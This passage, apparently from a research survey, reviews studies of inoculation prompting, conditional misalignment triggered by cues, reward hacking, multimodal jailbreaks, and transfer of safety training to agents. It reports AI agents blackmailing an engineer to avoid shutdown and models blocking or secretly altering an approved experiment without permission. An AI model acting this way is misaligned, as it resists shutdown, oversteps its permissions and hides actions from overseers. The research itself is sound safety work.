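The method can also weaken an ordinary shortcut. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others scored 0 to 2, while the test data reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews that mention ambiance score higher prevented most of the accuracy loss that the shortcut would have caused. As with PRISM's list of cues for reward models, the developer has to know about a shortcut to describe it.

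### Less to learn, or a switch?

These results have two rival explanations. Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt removes the need for a general change. A model instructed to be evil already assigns high probability to bad answers, so training on them produces little error and little pressure to change its behaviour elsewhere. On the other account, the model learns the bad behaviour as usual, but the prompt becomes the trigger for it.

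The worked example contains both effects. A prompt that asks for the behaviour reduces total learning from 1 to 0.2, and half of what remains is tied to the prompt. The dispute is therefore about how much each effect contributes, which irrelevant prompts help to measure. An irrelevant prompt does not explain the bad answers, so it should protect a model only if it acts as a switch.

The original experiments favoured the first explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt mentioning subtle errors in the model's code prevented emergent misalignment, while a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention them failed, as did a meaningless string. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse than relevant ones. In four of their five tests, prompts that produced the behaviour more strongly before training protected against it better, with correlations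 from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth test gave no correlation because the model did not follow any of the prompts before training.

A later replication of seven set-ups from these two papers had more mixed results. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, suppressed some traits in five of the seven. In the Spanish-and-capitals set-up they instead made the traits generalise better, and one coding set-up was inconclusive. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Replacing the fixed prompt with many rephrasings, thousands in the larger datasets, usually restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups the unwanted trait returned as well. Similarly, both kinds of behaviour get stronger in the worked example when the number of prompts goes from one to nine. The replication trained each condition only once, so the direction across set-ups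 is more reliable than any single result.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation protects better when it uses a smaller bank of prompts. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the uniform prompt that best suppresses a behaviour is also the one most likely to trigger it later.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether cues from training could trigger misaligned behaviour after three common remedies: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked the standard questions for emergent misalignment, first unchanged and then with those cues added.

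For the first remedy, they mixed the insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix with up to 90% insecure code. They then added a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. Under this prompt, misalignment was 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1 when only 20% of the mix was insecure code, and 25% and 43% when 90% was.

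The cue here is probably the coding format, which is part of the content within a channel, rather than the system prompt that delivered it. The standard test had no system prompt, so the comparison alone cannot rule out an effect of adding one. But the earlier results with Python formatting in the question support the format explanation.

An experiment with recipes avoids this ambiguity, because the cue is only a topic in the user's message. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, but never when asked about a road trip. The rate was 4.3% when it was asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry.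 These rates are low, but the questions were not about recipes, so the topic brought out broader misbehaviour than the training data contained.

Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, GPT-4o's misalignment was near zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. This removed nearly all of the effect, though the rate with the coding prompt was still higher than in a model without the bad training.

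#### Inoculation prompts as triggers

GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching were almost never misaligned on standard questions. But when the questions mentioned preparing a class and a legitimate purpose, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Explaining why the user wanted the code had therefore reduced general misalignment in GPT-4.1 without preventing misalignment in contexts that resembled the training data.

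In inoculation proper, the cue is usually the system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Afterwards, harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also produced misaligned answers, though they had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Simple obedience might explain misbehaviour under the evil prompt, which openly asks for malice, but it would not explain misbehaviour under a request for truth.

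In another experiment, the behaviour depended on both kinds of cue, a format requested in the user's message and the content of the system prompt. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions required a distinctive answer format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. When training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten models almost never did so without a system prompt. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. When the user's message didn't include the distinctive format, the models behaved normally.

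Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

#### The model's own outputs and reasoning

In the experiments above, models learned from answers written by other models or people. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, either its own or another model's, with an inoculation prompt that described the behaviour. When they restored that prompt and asked the standard questions, misalignment was 11.6% after training on GPT-4.1's own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Harmless or opposite prompts no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. But a similar change did not help Qwen3-32B, so training a model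 on its own outputs does not reliably fix the problem.

Training on data from a model that reasoned before answering also reduced misalignment. Under the restored prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's answers, but only 3.1% of the time after training on the reasoning model's answers with the reasoning included. A written explanation that the user wants a wrong answer may have the same effect as an inoculation prompt. But removing the reasoning text from the data raised the rate only to 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something else, such as differences in the answers or the empty reasoning tags left in the data.

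### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Anthropic has reported a much more favourable result from its production reinforcement learning, where models had learned reward hacking. According to Dubiński and colleagues, an inoculation prompt telling the models that reward hacking was acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began to use inoculation prompting in training Claude.

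The two findings are compatible because they come from tests under different conditions. Anthropic's tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they could show a large reduction in misalignment whether or not the prompt had come to trigger it. The training also differed in ways that should help. The models learned from their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning, and cheating on a coding test is less closely associated with malice than posing as a dictator. When Anthropic added the prompt to finished transcripts and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tasks.

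Results from other laboratories conflict. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, but those that learned to cheat under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

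Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then expressed this view in conversation and defended it in debate. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models with no inoculation. This suggests that accepting the behaviour is not enough to remove the pressure for a general change.

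This suggests that the prompt must be present while the model learns, as the switch explanation predicts. But the documents had made the model somewhat misaligned before it learned to cheat, and Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour. A prompt and a set of documents may also give the model different beliefs, even if it describes those beliefs in the same way.

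### Which prompts bring a behaviour back

If instructions with opposite meanings can both act as triggers, the wording of a prompt is a poor guide to its effect. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared wording with the model's internal state as guides to that effect. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, including medical and legal advice, then tried many system prompts. With no system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. With the original "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, the rate was 48.1%, although some of those answers may again come from the models simply obeying the prompt.

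For each prompt, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began its answer and measured how similar they were to the average activations for the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misalignment was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter model. For similarity in the meaning of the text, the correlations were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51. When the inoculated trait was writing in capitals, the correlations for activation similarity were 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation with misalignment.

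The results offer a way to rank prompts for testing. A developer who keeps the training examples could check which common system prompts put the model into an internal state similar to the one those examples produce, instead of guessing from the prompts' wording. The results do not show that this state causes the behaviour, because the researchers did not alter the state directly.

A related method has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learns a special token that marks unsafe training examples. Misalignment rose when prompts imitated the training prompt by mentioning "quarantine mode". It also rose with many prompts that negated the training prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms.

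Some remedies try to stop the cue from triggering the behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training in which the inoculated model sees the inoculation prompt again but learns to answer as it would without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a version with a password in the inoculation prompt and clean examples paired with incorrect passwords. The clean examples encourage the model to distinguish the exact password from similar text, which an ordinary fixed prompt does not. Both methods require the developer to know the cue. Anyone who wrote an inoculation prompt does, but accidental cues have to be found first.

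### Tracing accidental cues to the data

Murray and colleagues built tools, including a program called SURF, to search for prompts that trigger a fault. SURF starts with a description of the fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. It combines features like "formal vocabulary" or "asks for yes or no" into test prompts, has a judge model score the responses, and gives more weight to features that appear in the worst cases. A test that varied only the system prompt could easily miss a fault triggered by something in the user's message, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's denial that 5+8=13.

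A second program, TURF, works backwards from a fault to the training data. It finds the training responses most similar to the faulty one and counts the features their prompts share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user merely asked a question in elaborate language. Of the 1,000 closest matches in its training data, 831 came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in all the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

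Format could also change how well the model reasoned. One of Tülu 3's datasets for extracting information used headings such as "Context:" and asked for one-word answers. When the researchers put logic problems into that style without asking for short answers, the model's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed little. A benchmark that used the same style would therefore understate Tülu 3's ability.

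These links between features and faults are correlations, so Murray and colleagues tested one by changing the training data. About 250 examples corrected questions that assumed false claims about inventions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new models after removing some of these corrections or adding examples that answered questions about real inventions. These models rejected fewer true claims, and all the versions still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

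## When safe behaviour carries over to new channels

Safety training covers only some of the inputs a model will receive, and the behaviour it teaches may not carry over to the others. Developers had this problem when they added images to models trained for safety on text, and when they gave tools to models trained for safety on chat. Some of the safe behaviour carried over in both cases, and how much depended on where the evidence of harm appeared and what the training responses contained.

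### Text-only training and benchmarks that leak

A VLM's language model processes the image together with the words, so Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that safety training for the language model alone should also protect against harmful images. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone to make harmful answers less probable and refusals more probable, while keeping its answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

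After unlearning with text alone, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer fell from 37.5% to 1.8% on a subset of JailbreakV, a collection of attacks that combine text and images. It fell from 76% to 8% on Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs harmless text with images designed to provoke a harmful answer. Unlearning with both images and text did worse, at 21% and 28%, and could take six times as much computation. However, the training images all came from one kind of attack, in which the picture shows a written request. This narrow data may explain the worse results, since ordinary fine-tuning on more varied image–text data brought the rates down to 7% and 8%.

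In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a less encouraging explanation for the success of text-only training: the text in most image-safety benchmarks already reveals the harm. They call this visual safety information leakage. A text-image pair that a judge labels unsafe leaks if the judge also labels the text alone unsafe. In one example, a picture of gambling comes with a request that mentions an online gambling site. On four benchmarks, fewer than 1% of all pairs were unsafe with the image but not without it.

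A judge model that ignored images would produce the same figure, so this check is weak by itself. The effects of training are better evidence. Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs whose text is harmless on its own. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions to remove wording that revealed what the picture showed, and the researchers discarded pairs that were mismatched or safe. In one pair, a question about getting fast results with "this equipment" accompanies a picture of drugs and syringes.

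The table gives the percentage of safe responses on two leaking benchmarks and on VLSBench, where a response counts as safe if it refuses or warns of the danger. Both kinds of training shown are ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none added | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | text only | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
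| LLaVA-1.5-7B | images and text | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none added | 87.2 | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | text only | 98.8 | 99.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | images and text | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.4 |

Text-only training kept up with image–text training on the leaking benchmarks but fell behind on VLSBench. It still helped there, though how much varied greatly between models. It achieved 83% of the improvement from image–text training for Qwen2-VL-7B and about half for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Reinforcement learning on image–text preferences did better for LLaVA, reaching 35%.

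Some of these gains may reflect general caution. VLSBench contains no harmless pairs, so a model that warned about everything would score 100%. In a test on 200 of its questions, removing the image raised the safety rate of the original Qwen2-VL-7B from 16% to 29.5%, even though the input no longer showed the hazard.

Hu and colleagues also tried Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning method. Their unlearned LLaVA scored above 95% on the leaking benchmarks but zero on two tests of general ability, where it produced repetitive text. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported that their model stayed useful, so the outcome may depend on training details. A different text-only unlearning method preserved most of LLaVA's abilities but scored only 11.7% on VLSBench.

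### Harm that only the image reveals

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared about 20,000 toxic images with captions that had the same meaning. The vision-language models resisted the toxic text about as well as their underlying language models did, but hardly resisted the images. This gap persists in newer models. In a pilot test reported in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), responses were safe 98.3% of the time when the text stated the harm and 53.3% when only the picture revealed it.

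Xiao and colleagues then read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. Half were responses to harmless questions about dangerous images, and half to questions and images that were each harmless but dangerous together. In 37% of the failures, the response showed no sign that the model had detected the hazard. In the other 63%, the model identified the dangerous element and used the image to work out an answer, but did not flag the danger. For example, when a user asked how to swap the components of "this mechanical item", the model identified the item as a firearm and gave advice anyway.

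Xiao and colleagues tested whether the refusals learned from text could work for these image-based requests. They took the model's average activations for harmful text that it refused, subtracted the average for image-based requests that it wrongly answered, and added the difference to its activations while it processed the image-based requests. This made refusal more likely. The model also refused more harmless questions, but at certain layers the effect on dangerous requests was much larger. The model therefore already had the ability to refuse, but the image had not activated it.

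Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for the neurons responsible for refusals in ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They set each candidate neuron to its average activation on harmless requests and checked whether a refusal became less likely. Because backup neurons can take over, they ran the search three times, switching off the neurons they had already found before each new run. They found between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model using harmful text, and between zero and nine using harmful images with a neutral question.

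Switching off the text neurons lowered refusals of openly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points, and lowered refusals by 20 points when the question was neutral and only the image was harmful. Switching off the visual neurons had no consistent effect. Many refusals of harmful images therefore seem to depend on the neurons that harmful text activates. However, the search could miss a visual mechanism spread thinly over many neurons, and a further analysis suggested that the visual signal is more spread out than the text signal.

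When the question asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed, the same ten models refused between 10 and 93% of harmful pictures, depending on the model. When the picture instead showed a harmful request in writing, every model refused more often, at rates between 62 and 100%. Those written requests also arrived through the image channel, so refusals depended more on whether the harm was in words than on the channel.

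Several projects have tried to strengthen shared neurons directly. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that tuning neurons shared across several languages and modalities, using only English safety data, improved safety against multimodal attacks. *SafeNexus* (2026) tuned neurons shared across text, images and audio, and video attacks succeeded less often even though the training included no video. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found only moderate overlap between modalities and partial transfer. These results are compatible with the shortage of purely visual neurons, because a shared neuron can be used for images without being specific to them.

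Transfer can also depend on which modality is missing from training. *OmniGuard* (2025), which describes a separate safety classifier for text, images, video and audio, reports strong transfer to modalities left out of training. But leaving out text made the classifier worse at judging spoken versions of written requests.

### Reasoning about the picture before answering

If models often notice a hazard but don't treat it as a reason for caution, training could explicitly teach them to make that connection. In *MSR-Align*, Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to do this. Each example has an image, an instruction and a written chain of reasoning that identifies the relevant part of the picture, cites a safety rule and explains the decision. For instance, when asked to describe everything about a person in a street photograph, the model should recognise a request for personal information,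 cite the privacy rule and decline.

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned three small VLMs on this data and on two earlier image–text safety datasets. On three benchmarks, the models trained on MSR-Align gave safe responses 93 to 99% of the time, compared with 55 to 75% for those trained on the other datasets. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, were 0.4 to 2.5 points lower than those of the original models.

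All the datasets contained images, so the advantage did not come from adding a channel. It may have come from the reasoning, but MSR-Align also went through strict quality filtering, and the datasets differ in their examples. Training on the same examples with the reasoning removed would give a fairer comparison. The three benchmarks did not include VLSBench, and MM-Vet does not measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

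### From chat to tool use

An agent can take actions, and it has input channels that a simple chatbot lacks, including tool descriptions and tool results such as the contents of an inbox. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how safety training at Anthropic carried over to this setting. In their tests, an AI agent in a fictional company faced dilemmas in which misconduct would serve its goals, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models in 2025, nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chat without tools.

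The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had a similar opportunity for misconduct and did not take it. After this training, the average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated responses under temporary instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and act transparently, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well, but it also discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these responses worked much better.

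| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row's data, a user described their own dilemma, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave advice. The data contained no agent scenarios. Training on it matched the result of the largest test-like dataset while using one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misalignment on held-out audit measures.

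The content of the responses mattered far more than the advice format, which did little by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The comparison does not show why the rewriting mattered, because a rewrite can also change the advice, its tone and its quality.

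Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement-learning exercises in which users made harmful requests in chat, and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of them. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for them. Performance on the agent tests improved faster than with plain chat exercises, by a margin the researchers call small but significant. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment does not show how much each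 contributed.

### A broken link or a missing lesson

The result with unused tools suggests that the original training taught the model to behave safely specifically in chat, and that varied contexts weakened the link between safe behaviour and chat. This explanation is an inference from the experiment, and Kutasov and colleagues do not give it. If it is right, the failure is an example of conditionalised behaviour, like the conditional misalignment described earlier, except that the behaviour tied to a context is good conduct. The explanation also fits the worked example in which varying the prompt made a behaviour more general.

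Two other results count against a link between good conduct and the chat setting as the main explanation. Near-copies of the tests showed good conduct in the very setting where it was missing, yet they helped little. The advice data worked very well even though it never left the chat setting. If the link to chat had been the main problem, the near-copies should have done more to break it than the advice data.

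Kutasov and colleagues propose instead that the model fell back on habits from pretraining where its safety training had left a gap. In their view, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. The success of training on stories about well-behaved AI supports this explanation, as does the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

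Neither result is decisive. Stories about good conduct are also a form of safety training and could help for other reasons. The effect of the name could equally mean that safe behaviour had become tied to the word "Claude", which, like the chat format, is a cue from training. Both explanations can be true, since one addresses why safety training failed to reach the agent setting and the other what the model did without it. To test the link directly, researchers could send a chat-trained model the same harmful requests with and without unused tool definitions. If the model refused less often when the tools were present, the chat format had been acting as a cue.

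### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Demonstrations of a behaviour don't show which principle is behind it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns from synthetic documents about its specification, which is the developer's account of how it should behave and why.

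The first demonstration used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first model favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data fitted both principles equally well, like the training examples for the three rules in the first section, and the documents determined which principle each model adopted.

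The same method reduced misconduct in agent tests, even though the fine-tuning consisted of short conversations without tools. The baseline in the table was fine-tuned on conversations that included written reasoning, but no documents.

| Model | Original misconduct | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

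Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning worked nearly as well alone. But the advantage of combining them may shrink with more data. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up as the number of examples increased towards 80,000, and unsafe behaviour approached zero with both methods. The transfer was also less distant than it seems, because the specification discussed self-preservation and protecting goals, the motives that the tests exploited. The model had therefore read about the temptation, even though it had never practised resisting it with tools.

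Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct and cases in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the latter fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

### Evidence that agent safety remains hard to generalise

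A model that does well on one set of tests can still fail on others. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for later models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an AI research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored zero on the earlier misconduct tests, blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. The researchers had searched for failures and refined this scenario against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

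*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) argues that part of the difficulty of carrying safe behaviour over to new tasks is inherent. Suppose a no-fly zone lies between a drone and its target. Moving the target by a metre barely changes the direct route, but it may switch the shortest safe route from one side of the zone to the other. Safe behaviour can therefore change more abruptly from task to task than behaviour that ignores safety, which makes it harder to infer from examples.

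Their theory measures this abruptness with the Lipschitz constant. If K(Q) is the best control rule for task Q, then

Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ over all pairs of tasks

For a class of simple linear control problems, a theorem establishes that Lip(K_safe) ≥ c · Lip(K_unsafe), where Lip is a control rule's Lipschitz constant and the safe rule must also withstand disturbances. The factor c can be arbitrarily large, but in some systems it is below 1, and then the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In the accompanying simulations, the estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently larger for the safe rule.

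In another experiment, a student language model with one billion parameters was trained to imitate its teacher, GPT-5.2, on customer-records tasks. The teacher's prompt included safety requirements in only one of the two versions. On familiar tasks, the student's error was similar, at 16.5 with the safety requirements and 15.8 without them. On new tasks, it was 25.9 with them and 16.9 without. The error measures how far the student departed from its teacher, not how much harm it would have caused. A larger model might also generalise better.

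This argument concerns learning by imitation, and Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that demonstrations of good behaviour alone transferred poorly. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations in which the relation between a task and how to do it safely is simpler. Teaching general principles might produce such a representation, but their experiments did not test that.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, reports a more encouraging result about a different question. He used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that carry some risk. For example, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much, and a safe agent has to find out instead of guessing. Plaut trained four open models for safety on such tasks and then for helpfulness. With S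 as the safety score after each course of training, he defined persistence as

[S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)]

On average, 84% of the safety gain remained. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Safety and helpfulness traded off closely across all the training combinations (R² = 0.77), and none of the trained models became both safe and helpful.

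The training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, so the persistence of safe behaviour doesn't show that it transfers. The starting scores are more relevant. All four models had already received safety training from their developers, yet they scored only 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3 for safety on ToolEmu. They tended to act at the first opportunity without gathering information. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not teach it to check details, such as a dose, before acting.

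### Conditions for transfer

The best-supported condition for safe behaviour to carry over is that the harm appears in a form the model learned to recognise in safety training, which for VLMs usually means words. The training comparisons on VLSBench and the refusal tests on ten models both support this, using different methods and mostly different models. The evidence comes mainly from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how strongly it applies to the largest current models.

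Training on responses that explain why an action is right has good but narrower support. The comparisons with Claude and the two Qwen models show large effects, but they come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme and rely on closely related tests of misconduct. MSR-Align supports the same conclusion for images, but its comparison is less controlled.

The evidence for varying the context is weaker. Adding unused tools and varying the system prompts helped only slightly, though this agrees with the inoculation experiments. In those experiments, rephrasing the prompts helped both wanted and unwanted behaviour spread, so variety helps only if the training responses are good.

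Safety training seems to need examples from some new channels but not others. Training on advice given in chat improved conduct with tools, while image–text data had a clear advantage over text alone on VLSBench. This is probably because the emails and tool results in the agent tests were text, so the model could apply what it had learned from language. With a photograph, it must also learn which visual details make a harmless sentence dangerous.
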